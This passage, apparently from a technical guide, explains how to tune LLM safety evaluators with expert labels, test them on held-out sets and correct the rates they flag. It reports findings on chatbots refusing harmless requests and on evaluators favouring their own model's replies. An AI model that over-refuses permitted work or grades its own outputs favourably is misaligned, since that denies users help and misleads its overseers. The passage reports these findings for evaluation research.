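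The retrieval rule may also have inflated the correlations. Raters presumably gave sarcastic replies high scores for inappropriate communication and default replies low ones. Since the software picked references in the same style as the new reply, an evaluator that merely copied the references' ratings could have done well. A researcher could easily check this by averaging the references' ratings and seeing how well that average alone predicts the human scores. Replies in production usually have no style label, so a developer who borrows this design would have to retrieve references by topic or similarity.

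The result also carries over poorly to dangerous advice. Reani and colleagues tested a deliberately harmful persona separately and left it out of the calibration set, so the harm scale was calibrated largely on differences between polite, cold and sarcastic replies. The average error of 0.8 points is also a poor guide to the miss rate, which depends on where the errors fall relative to the score at which a reply counts as unsafe. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the three generators, so it graded many of its own replies.

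### Rewriting the rubric by hand

A rule can cover more cases than an example. Once the physician's point about the urgency of a referral is in the rubric, it applies to strokes and allergic reactions as well as chest pain. Such rules come from the reviewers' written reasons, and a few similar reasons may be enough to show what the rubric is missing.

OpenAI used a small set of human labels in this way. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke down a safety policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm into simple true-or-false statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology, that it states the chatbot can't comply, or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

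The researchers labelled 518 synthetic replies by hand. The chatbot should have complied with the request in 268 cases, refused briefly in 132, and refused with some empathy in 118. They then adjusted the grader's prompts by hand to better match these labels. The largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6%, while three smaller ones reached 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. A developer who still sees many errors after days of rewording a rubric may therefore gain more from a stronger model than from further rewording.

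Mu and colleagues measured this accuracy on the same 518 replies they used to tune the prompts, and they did not report the accuracy before tuning. The figures therefore do not show how much tuning improved accuracy or how well the grader would do on new replies.

To use the grader in training, they added its answers to the score of an ordinary reward model that measured only helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

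Each φ is a number derived from the grader's answers, such as the probability that a reply is judgemental, and each w is a weight. The software set the weights so that good replies scored higher than bad ones in synthetic comparisons. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and when the policy changes, a developer can edit a statement and refit the weights without collecting thousands of new labels.

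### Rewriting the rubric with an optimiser

An optimiser automates this rewriting. The *Judge Alignment* documentation for MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building machine-learning applications, lists three optimisers: GEPA, SIMBA and MemAlign. All three start from replies that both the evaluator and a person have judged.

MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* describes a cycle in which a language model examines the evaluator's record alongside human feedback and proposes better instructions. By default, GEPA can make four evaluation calls per training example, or 200 calls for 50 labelled replies. SIMBA also searches for a prompt that does better on labelled cases. It was once MLflow's default, and Microsoft documents it as the default.

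The current default is MemAlign, which combines rewriting with few-shot examples. As MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* explains, a language model condenses the reviewers' comments into general guidelines and adds them to the evaluator's instructions. The software also stores individual cases, and for each new reply it gives the evaluator all the guidelines and the five most similar cases. If a physician later withdraws a correction, the developer can delete it along with the guidelines derived from it, which is hard to do with a fine-tuned model.

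MLflow requires at least ten labelled replies for GEPA and recommends that each label make up at least 30% of the set. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, a guide from the company that created MLflow, says 50 to 100 work better. The same workflow can tune Databricks' built-in safety judge, but not judges that grade a whole conversation. LangSmith's few-shot examples have the same restriction, so these tools are poorly suited to harm that builds up over many messages, such as a chatbot gradually reinforcing a delusion.

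The vendors' pages explain how the tools work but are weak evidence that the tools help. MLflow and Databricks both advertise improvements of 30–50% without describing an experiment that produced these figures. Databricks' *MemAlign* does describe a benchmark, with up to 50 training examples per dataset. The optimiser often exceeded 90% accuracy on examples it had already seen, well ahead of the other optimisers, but on new examples it roughly tied with them on most criteria.

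Computing costs are unlikely to determine the choice of optimiser, because paying a physician to label 50 replies costs far more than any of the tuning runs Databricks reports. It reports that tuning a judge with MemAlign costs about $0.03 and takes 40 seconds, against $1–5 and 9–85 minutes with the other optimisers. MemAlign may add up to a second to each later verdict because it has to search for similar cases.

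A bigger risk is that an optimiser improves the wrong metric. MLflow's sample code for checking a tuned judge measures only how often the judge's verdicts match human labels before and after tuning, so the developer should also measure the miss rate and false alarm rate. An edit can also make the judge get cases wrong that it used to get right, and these errors can build up over repeated rounds.

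### Whether elaborate designs pay

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, used four benchmarks to compare several ways of building an evaluator. The one on safety consists of 596 replies from HarmBench, a public test of whether models carry out harmful requests. Three people had marked each reply 0 or 1, and RAND added up the marks for a score from 0 to 3.

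The simplest design gave the evaluator HarmBench's original rubric in a single prompt. In a second design, called metaprompting, a language model first rewrote the rubric in more detail. In a third, a language model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fourth searched for better instructions and examples using an optimiser from DSPy, the software library that also supplies GEPA and SIMBA. The table gives the average error on HarmBench as a share of the scale, so 0.1 means 0.3 points out of 3.

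| Evaluator | Original rubric | Optimised prompt | Sub-criteria | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.469 | 0.235 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.218 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.196 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.251 | 0.437 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.387 | 0.437 |

The original rubric had the lowest error with all five models. The optimised prompt came close with four of them, but with GPT-4.1 it made the error almost five times as large. The rewritten rubric produced nearly the same large error with four models, which suggests the rubric itself was faulty, perhaps because it pushed most replies to the same score.

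This is good evidence against trusting an elaborate design without testing it, but weaker evidence against tuning on human feedback, because Dev and colleagues didn't use human labels for tuning. They gave the optimiser synthetic replies that GPT-4.1 had written and another model had graded. They suspect that the optimiser adapted to quirks of these replies that real ones didn't share. The original rubric also had an advantage, since HarmBench's creators wrote it specifically for this task. A developer with a first draft of a rubric for medical advice probably has more to gain from corrections.

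The RAND result appears to contradict that of Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that models grade more accurately when each question covers one specific thing. The difference may lie in where the questions come from. OpenAI's researchers wrote their own statements and checked the grader's answer to each one, whereas RAND had a language model write the sub-criteria and had human scores only for the reply as a whole.

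RAND's test on biology answers fits this explanation. Biologists had already listed the points a good answer should contain, and grading these points one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, though a difference that small could be chance. Splitting a rubric therefore seems most useful when the model is weaker and experts have written the list. It also requires a separate call to the model for every item.

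### Mapping the evaluator's scores to human scores

Sometimes an evaluator detects the right things but uses the labels differently from people. For example, it might give 4 out of 5 to replies that physicians consider unsafe. The developer can then leave the prompt alone and convert the scores afterwards to match people's.

Van den Burg and colleagues do this with a linear mapping. They turn every verdict into a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for the chosen label. If Z contains the evaluator's verdicts on N replies and Y contains the human labels for the same replies, the method looks for the matrix W that minimises

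‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second term, with λ set to 0.000001, mainly ensures that there is a solution even if the evaluator never uses one of the labels. The solution is

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. For a new verdict z, the method computes zᵀW and picks the human label with the highest value.

With verdicts coded this way, ZᵀZ contains counts of how often the evaluator used each label, and ZᵀY contains counts of how often each of its labels coincided with each human label. W is therefore almost exactly a table of the proportions of human labels within each evaluator label. The mapping replaces each of the evaluator's labels with the label that people most often gave to the same replies.

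Van den Burg and colleagues tested this mapping on the same 29 tasks and three models they used to test few-shot examples. They normally fitted the mapping on 100 labelled items and tested it on 300 others, repeating this with ten random splits. Agreement with people rose by an average of 142% relative to the untuned evaluators.

That percentage is so large because some untuned evaluators hardly ever agreed with people. On the fluency of summaries, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 4.5% to 79.7%, a relative gain of almost 1,700%. On the medical response types, it rose from 5.6% to 79.9%. Without these two tasks, Claude's average relative gain drops from 117% to about 14%. Its median gain across all 29 tasks is about 5 percentage points, and its agreement fell on four tasks.

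The mapping is good at correcting consistent differences in how people and models use labels. In the medical task, the nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", and one or two labelled examples per category were enough to correct most of this difference. A mapping can also carry over to similar tasks. When the researchers fitted one to coherence judgements on one dataset, it improved agreement on three related datasets for all three models.

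But a mapping can't separate replies that the evaluator gave the same label. If the evaluator labels both the chest-pain reply and a sound answer about heartburn "safe", both get the same new label. The high agreement after mapping may also be largely due to how common one label is. When three very different models rated the risk level of medical queries, the mapping raised their agreement with the nurse from 21–43% to 85.0–85.3%. We would expect such similar results if the mapping turned nearly every verdict into the nurse's most frequent label.

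This can be disastrous for safety. The suspicious evaluator from the earlier example flagged 145 of 1,000 replies, of which 45 were unsafe and 100 were safe. Because most of the flagged replies were safe, the mapping would change every "unsafe" verdict to "safe". Agreement with people would rise from 89.5% to 95%, but the evaluator would miss all of the unsafe replies instead of 10% of them.

The developer can avoid this by keeping the proportions and choosing a threshold. Of the replies the suspicious evaluator flagged, 31% were unsafe, compared with 0.6% of those it passed. If the developer sends a physician every reply with at least a 5% chance of being unsafe, the physician still reads all 145 flagged replies. A score from 1 to 10 gives the developer more possible thresholds than a yes/no verdict. If the labelled set contains a higher proportion of unsafe replies than ordinary traffic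 does, the developer first has to weight the counts, as when estimating a miss rate.

### Fine-tuning the evaluator

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on many conversations labeled with human verdicts, adjusting its weights to make those verdicts more probable. The evaluator can then learn patterns that nobody has put into words, and its prompt can stay short. But fine-tuning needs far more labels than the other methods, and a policy change can make many of those labels obsolete.

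Mu and colleagues compared their rule-based grader with this approach. They trained a reward model, in effect a fine-tuned evaluator that returns a single number, on human safety ratings. Annotators who knew the policy well rated four replies to each of about 6,700 conversations. The researchers then used each evaluator to train a chatbot, and people checked the results. The chatbot trained with human ratings gave replies that were 100% free of disallowed content, but it answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. With the rule-based grader, 97.3% of replies were free of disallowed content, and the chatbot answered 97.0% of harmless requests.

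The human ratings caused a worse problem at first, when the chatbot from the first training run refused every harmless request in the test. The annotators had rated too few refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model had few examples of such refusals receiving a low score. The researchers had to repair the data before using it. When they cut the human ratings to 518 replies, to match the set used for the grader's prompts, the resulting chatbot did slightly worse than the rule-based one on both safety and over-refusal. They call this a rough estimate because different people had labelled the two sets. The study measured the chatbots, so it tests the evaluators only indirectly.

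In WildReward, described earlier, a few hundred bad labels out of 186,000 changed how a reward model treated refusals. Wrong labels in training data are harder to fix than wrong examples in a prompt, which a developer can easily find and delete. The labels leave no visible trace in the finished evaluator, so the developer has to find them in the data and train again.

A fine-tuned evaluator can also fall behind newer models. Dev and colleagues included Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading. Its error on HarmBench was 0.346, while the five general-purpose models with the original rubric had errors between 0.098 and 0.146. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to Prometheus's older, weaker base model. But Prometheus wasn't trained on HarmBench's human labels, so its result doesn't show what a developer would gain by fine-tuning a current model on thousands of expert corrections.

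### Choosing a method

The number of replies labelled "unsafe" matters more than the total number of labels. A developer with 300 labels, six of them "unsafe", can learn a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about misses. No experiment has established exact boundaries between the methods, so the ranges in the table are a judgement based on the amounts of data in these studies and on the assumption that at least a third of the labels are "unsafe".

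| Expert labels | What to try | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Rewrite the rubric by hand; add two or three corrections with reasons | The sample is too small to show whether the change helped |
| 20 to 100 | Compare the rewritten rubric with retrieved examples or an optimiser | The evaluator memorises the tuning cases |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also fit a mapping and choose a threshold for the miss rate | The mapping follows the most common label |
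| Several thousand | Also fine-tune a model, and compare it with the best prompt | Unbalanced or outdated labels |

A developer should start with one clear rubric and the strongest model the budget allows, and add anything more complicated only if it does better on the held-out set. The RAND results and the gap between OpenAI's small and large graders both support this order.

If a person will check every flagged reply and the evaluator only sorts them, the developer can accept more automation. LangSmith adds each correction to the prompt, which is convenient in this case, provided that somebody also samples the replies the evaluator passes. If the verdicts decide whether a chatbot is released, or serve as its training reward, a second expert should approve each correction before it enters the prompt. Readable changes, such as a new rule or a different threshold, are better here because a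 reviewer can see what they do and reverse them. High stakes also justify using more labels for testing than for tuning. With 60 labelled replies, a developer of the medical chatbot might use 15 to rewrite the rule on referrals and pick three examples, and keep the other 45 to test whether the new evaluator misses fewer emergencies.

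## Testing the tuned evaluator on held-out human labels

Suppose the new evaluator catches more emergencies than the old one among the 45 replies the developer kept back. Before relying on that result, the developer must check that those replies weren't near-copies of the tuning cases and that enough of them were unsafe for the difference to be meaningful. The developer can also use the measured error rates to correct the share of unsafe replies that the evaluator reports in production.

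### Splitting the labels

The developer needs three sets of labelled replies. The example set supplies the few-shot examples and any training data. The developer uses the development set to compare rubrics, read the errors and pick a threshold, and doesn't use the test set until all these choices are final.

A random split isn't enough, because collections of labelled replies contain many near-duplicates. Three versions of a chatbot may have answered the same question about chest pain, or a tester may have written forty variants of one hostile prompt. If one variant is in the example set and another is in the test set, the software may retrieve the first as a reference for the second, and the evaluator can then copy its label. The developer should therefore group replies that share a conversation, a prompt template or a close paraphrase, and keep each group in one set. Forty variants of one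 prompt also provide much less information than forty unrelated prompts, so the test set may provide less evidence than its number of replies suggests.

Before opening the test set, the developer should write down the highest acceptable miss rate and false alarm rate, the threshold for a flag, and the rule for combining the physicians' votes. Someone who sees a 20% miss rate before setting a limit can easily find reasons to accept it. If the evaluator fails and the developer rewrites the rubric after reading the test errors, the test set has become a development set, and scores on it will look better with each further round.

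An overall miss rate can hide a weakness in one harm category. Suppose the test set has 50 unsafe replies, 40 about drug doses and 10 about emergencies. An evaluator that catches 39 of the first group and 5 of the second has an overall miss rate of 12%, but it misses half of the emergencies. The developer should report both error rates for each harm category and each generator, with the number of replies behind each figure. Generators fail in different ways, so an evaluator tuned on one generator's obvious mistakes may miss another's subtler ones.

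### How much a small test can show

An evaluator that catches 16 of 20 unsafe replies has an estimated sensitivity of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. With so few replies, luck plays a large part. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. It includes every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, which works out as

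(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of unsafe replies. For 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the evaluator may be missing anything from 8% to 42% of unsafe replies. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows if the evaluator keeps catching 80%.

| Unsafe replies in the test set | Caught | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
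| 20 | 16 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 40 | 11% to 33% |
| 100 | 80 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 160 | 15% to 26% |

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which fails badly on small tests. If the evaluator catches all 20 unsafe replies, this interval has zero width, which implies that the evaluator never misses. The Wilson interval still includes miss rates of up to 16%. To get the whole Wilson interval for the miss rate below 10%, a developer needs at least 35 unsafe replies in the test set, even if the evaluator catches every one.

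Comparing two versions of the evaluator on the same replies takes a different calculation, which uses only the replies on which the versions differ. Suppose the old version caught 13 of the 20 and the new one catches 16, including four that the old one missed, but misses one that the old one caught. Five tosses of a fair coin split 4 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, 37.5% of the time, so the developer has little evidence of an improvement.

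*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies the same idea to testing model updates. People label only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree, because cases on which they agree can't change the measured difference between the versions. A judge model may choose which disagreements people read first, as long as it chooses each case before that case is labeled and every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. Under these conditions, a poor judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. To compare two evaluators this way, a physician would read only the replies on which their verdicts conflict. Nobody would read the replies that both evaluators pass, so this method can't replace measuring the miss rate.

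### Correcting the flagged rate

If an evaluator flags 8% of a chatbot's replies, the true share of unsafe replies could be higher or lower than 8%. Call the true share θ. The evaluator flags unsafe replies at a rate equal to its sensitivity (1 minus the miss rate), and safe replies at its false alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). So

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ),

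and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers.

If the evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 and flags 8% of replies, the true share of unsafe replies is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 6.5%. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 800, of which about 520 are unsafe and 280 are false alarms, and it misses another 130 unsafe ones. The flagged rate is too high because false alarms outnumber misses. If more than about 13% of the replies were unsafe, misses would outnumber false alarms and the flagged rate would be too low.

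The corrected rate is uncertain partly because the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a small test. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that covers both the errors in those estimates and the sampling of production replies. Suppose the test had 20 unsafe replies, of which the evaluator caught 16, and 100 safe ones, of which it flagged 3. If the evaluator has graded 10,000 production replies, their formula gives an interval of 0.6% to 10.7% for the true rate, and grading a million would hardly narrow it.

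Labelling more unsafe replies wouldn't help much either. With 200 of them instead of 20, the interval would still run from 0.4% to 9.9%. Labelling 1,000 safe replies instead of 100 would narrow it to between 4.8% and 9.2%. More than nine in ten production replies are safe, so a small error in the false alarm rate affects far more replies than an equal error in the miss rate. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that uses a small pilot to divide a fixed number of labels between safe and unsafe replies. In this example, the rule gives four or five safe replies for every unsafe one. A developer who mainly wants to know the miss rate should still label more unsafe replies.

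The correction is nearly useless for very rare harms. OpenAI estimates a rate of 0.01% for signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an evaluator with these error rates would flag about 3% of all messages. If the specificity estimate were off by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected figure would shift by 0.13 points, which is 13 times the true rate. The formula can also give a negative number, which Lee and colleagues truncate to zero.

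The pass mark for deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough needs the same correction. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a model's true failure rate is below a limit fixed in advance. If the limit is 10% unsafe replies, the evaluator would flag 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.10, or 10.7%, of the replies from a chatbot exactly at the limit. The test subtracts a safety margin from this figure, based on the number of labels, so that a chatbot at or above the limit passes at most about 5% of the time. With 20 unsafe and 100 safe labels, a chatbot passes only if the evaluator flags less than 7.7% of its replies. A chatbot with 8% of its replies flagged therefore fails, although the best estimate of its true failure rate is only 6.5%. With 1,000 safe labels, the cut-off rises to about 9% and the same chatbot passes.

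Feng and colleagues tried the test on data about toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. It did much worse than an ideal version that knew the evaluator's error rates exactly, and they attribute the gap to having to estimate those rates from a few labels. If the evaluator is poor enough, a developer gets better results by ignoring it and running a test on the human labels alone.

### When the error rates don't carry over

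This assumes the evaluator has the same sensitivity and specificity in use as on the test set. Suppose a developer retrains the chatbot, and its unsafe replies become subtler, like the late referral in the chest-pain case. The evaluator's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50, but nobody measures it again. If the evaluator still flags 8% of replies, the developer will report a true rate of 6.5%, as before. The actual rate is 0.05 / 0.47, or about 10.6%.

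The assumption allows the share of unsafe replies to differ between the test set and production, so a developer can test on a set that is half unsafe and apply the correction to traffic that is mostly safe. But the unsafe replies in the test set must be about as hard to recognise as those in production. Unsafe replies to deliberately hostile prompts may be much easier or much harder to recognise. If the evaluator's errors depend on something the developer can observe, such as the length of the reply, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also extends its estimation method to judges that do better on some kinds of output.

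Another method, prediction-powered inference, skips the separate error rates. The developer takes the share of unsafe replies in a labelled random sample and adjusts it using the evaluator's verdicts on everything else:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample).

Suppose physicians read a random 500 of 10,000 replies and call 6.4% unsafe, while the evaluator flags 8.4% of those 500 and 8.0% of all 10,000. The sample apparently contains a slightly higher share of suspicious replies than the full set. With λ = 1, the correction subtracts the full 0.4-point difference, lowering the estimate from 6.4% to 6.0%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ according to how closely the evaluator's verdicts follow the human labels, so it gives a useless evaluator almost no weight.

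Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled replies are a random part of the replies being measured. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled set has a different share of bad answers from the replies being measured, unless its errors cancel out. So a developer with a random sample from the current chatbot should use PPI++, and one whose test set has extra unsafe replies added should use Rogan–Gladen.

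Reusing an old test set for a new generator requires no new labels, but it can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to exam questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

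The judges were much better at grading Qwen than Gemma 3. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a useless one has a J of 0. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the assumed rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model at least identified the right winner, though it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

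These judges were far worse than the evaluator in our example, whose J is 0.77, and they graded exam answers rather than safety. But the shared correction also gave misleading results in mathematics, where the judges' J values for the two models were closer and the models were practically tied. A safety team should therefore label some replies from every new generator and compare the evaluator's J on them with its J on the old generator's replies. Fiedler treats a clear difference as a strong warning against a shared correction, but he doesn't take the lack of one as proof that sharing is safe, since a small sample may miss a real difference.

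### Separating the evaluator's effect from the generator's

When several evaluators score several generators, it is hard to tell from averages why a score is high. The generator may be good, or the evaluator may give high scores in general or to that generator in particular. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical model that estimates all three effects together. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

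Their model is a Bayesian generalised linear model. For scores from 1 to 10, it assumes that each reply gets a hidden value φ on a continuous scale, and that a series of cut-points divides this scale into the ten scores. The hidden value is a sum:

φ = β₀ + β₁[grader] + β₂ × generator + β₃[grader, generator].

β₀ is the overall level. β₁ measures how lenient each grader is compared with the average, whether the grader is a person or a model. The generator variable is +1 for one model and −1 for the other, so twice β₂ is the difference in quality between them. β₃ has a separate value for each pair of grader and generator, and it picks up favouritism. The Bayesian part means that the analysis returns a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single number. This is useful because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* points out, such data are often noisy or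 limited.

In one worked example, a fictional researcher, Florence, has answers from two models, A and B. She grades the answers, as do two evaluators, one built on A and the other on B. The fitted statistical model shows that the evaluators are stricter than Florence and that A's answers are better overall. The evaluator built on A also gives A's answers higher scores than the other effects would predict, while the one built on B gives them lower scores than predicted. This suggests that each evaluator favours its own model, but some of the relevant ranges overlap, so Florence would need more data to be sure.

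The data are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but can't show how common favouritism is. Without her own grades, Florence could see that the two evaluators disagree about A, but not which one is closer to human judgement.

Florence's graders are another example of why a low agreement score can be misleading. They mostly disagreed about how strict to be. Their Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, but it rises substantially when Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average leniency from the model's predictions. A developer can often fix a difference in strictness by moving the threshold, whereas random disagreement would call for a clearer rubric or a better evaluator.

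For a yes/no safety evaluator, the developer can use a binary-outcome version of the statistical model. Measuring leniency alone is too coarse, because a lenient evaluator has more misses but fewer false alarms. The developer can add the physicians' label as a variable and let its effect differ between generators, which gives a separate miss rate and false alarm rate for each generator. If the model is hierarchical, the estimates for generators with few labels can also draw on data from the others.

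### How many human labels an evaluator can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that adding automated verdicts to human labels can at most double the effective number of human labels when the evaluator is no better at its task than the generator is. In that case, 500 human labels plus an unlimited supply of verdicts can't give a more precise estimate than 1,000 human labels alone. Developers hope for a much larger gain, with a few hundred human labels and a huge number of verdicts matching the precision of many thousands of human labels.

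The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best choice of λ. That method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the evaluator's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the generator's own score. Putting one half into the formula gives the factor of two.

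In safety testing, the chatbot's score is the share of its replies that are safe, so the condition holds when the evaluator makes at least as many errors as the chatbot gives unsafe replies. The suspicious evaluator from the earlier table meets it, with 105 errors against 50 unsafe replies in 1,000. Its ρ² is 0.24, so using it makes each human label worth about 1.3 labels without it. The theorem doesn't apply to the moderate evaluator, which makes 40 errors, but using that evaluator still makes each label worth only 1.5.

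The condition is easier to meet when the chatbot is safer. If 99% of replies are safe, an evaluator that agrees with people 99% of the time can still at most double the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit of 2/ε for prediction-powered inference, where ε is the number of evaluator errors per unsafe reply. If a chatbot gives 50 unsafe replies in 1,000, the evaluator can cut the number of labels needed by 90% only if it makes at most 10 errors in those 1,000.

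The theorem assumes that both the human labels and the verdicts are yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the method is unbiased without any prior information about how the evaluator errs. Dorner and colleagues obtained a similar limit for evaluators that return a probability, though only for prediction-powered inference. In their tests on multiple-choice questions with yes/no verdicts, the best possible factor exceeded two only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below two. When GPT-4 judged comparisons of chatbot answers, the factor was below two for every model.

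They also prove that high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. An evaluator that agrees with people on a share r of replies can still be off by 1 − r in either direction on a generator's overall score. An evaluator with 95% agreement could therefore rank two chatbots in the wrong order even if their shares of safe replies differ by up to 10 percentage points.

Dorner and colleagues describe some ways around the limit. A specialised evaluator may be much better at recognising bad answers than the generator is at avoiding them, and a developer testing a weak, cheap chatbot may have a far stronger evaluator available. Sampling different kinds of replies separately can help a little, but in their experiments it rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without an evaluator. *Pay Only for Disagreement* avoids the limit differently, by sampling non-uniformly and testing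 only whether an update made things worse. Reusing error rates from an earlier generator also isn't covered by the theorem, but carries the risk that Fiedler demonstrated.

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, using an evaluator can make the estimate worse. If the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on users' preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

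Evaluators are still worth using to search for dangerous replies, because these limits apply to estimating a rate. For that estimate, a few hundred physician labels may provide most of the information anyway.

### What to report

Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of publishing the evaluator's raw score with no correction and no interval. Fiedler adds a checklist for corrected scores. Applied to safety, their advice means that a report should contain:

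- the raw flagged rate and the corrected rate, with the name of the correction method
- the number of safe and unsafe replies with human labels, how the developer chose them, and which generators wrote them
- the evaluator's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval
- an interval for the corrected rate, and the sources of uncertainty it covers
- for a comparison of generators, the difference in J between them, also with an interval.

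In the running example, the developer would report that the evaluator flagged 8% of 10,000 replies and that the corrected rate is 6.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 10.7%. An interval this wide shows that the test was too small to support much of a claim. When J is low or differs between generators, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction method that gives the most favourable result.

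Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. When physicians disagree, the corrected rate, like the miss rate, depends on the rule for combining their votes. The developer should report the corrected rate under each plausible rule if the choice of rule could change whether the chatbot passes.

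## How closely safety evaluators agree with human raters

Two 2026 studies report kappas between 0.66 and 0.74 for safety evaluators against human raters, about the same as agreement between people. In another 2026 study, people's average safety scores were up to six times the evaluators'. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers asked the evaluators to judge and how they chose the texts.

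Reasoning models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how often these models give a safe-looking answer after a harmful trace. Their evaluators scored traces and answers from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as physical harm and child safety, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise when differences between demographic groups matter, such as when a Catholic diocese hires a director of religious education. The models became more accurate, but some of their explanations became more harmful. An automated evaluator compared a model's explanations from before and after training and judged whether the later one was worse.

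In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 consultations from the HealthBench medical benchmark to Japanese healthcare. Their evaluators decided whether a reply met each item of a physician-checked rubric. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven models pick the safer of two replies to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm.

| Study | Sample | Human raters | Evaluators | Evaluator with people | People with each other |
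|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reasoning traces | Part of 80 texts, balanced across types of failure | 3 annotators | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 | Kappa 0.708 | Kappa 0.623 |
| Li and colleagues, final answers | The rest of the 80 texts | The same 3 | The same 2 | Kappa 0.741 | Kappa 0.683 |
| Pan and colleagues | 200 pairs of explanations, half of them flagged beforehand | 2 language-technology researchers | DeepSeek-Chat | Kappa 0.66, accuracy 82.5% | Kappa 0.72 |
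| Hisada and colleagues | 997 rubric verdicts on 77 consultations | 2 physicians per consultation | Several current models | F1 0.80–0.85 | F1 0.76, kappa 0.51 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs of replies | 3 trained annotators per pair | 11 models, now outdated | 62–71% agreement | – |

The tasks differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking. The Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, within the 71–77% range that OpenAI reported for clinicians rating replies to users in mental distress. Medical replies may be harder to agree on than the texts in the other studies.

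A simple evaluator can also reach a kappa near 0.7. On the 200 pairs in DART, a toxicity classifier, a much smaller model that detects abusive language, reached 0.68, compared with 0.66 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.71 for GPT-4. A developer should therefore try a small classifier before crediting a language model with good judgement.

### What a balanced sample hides

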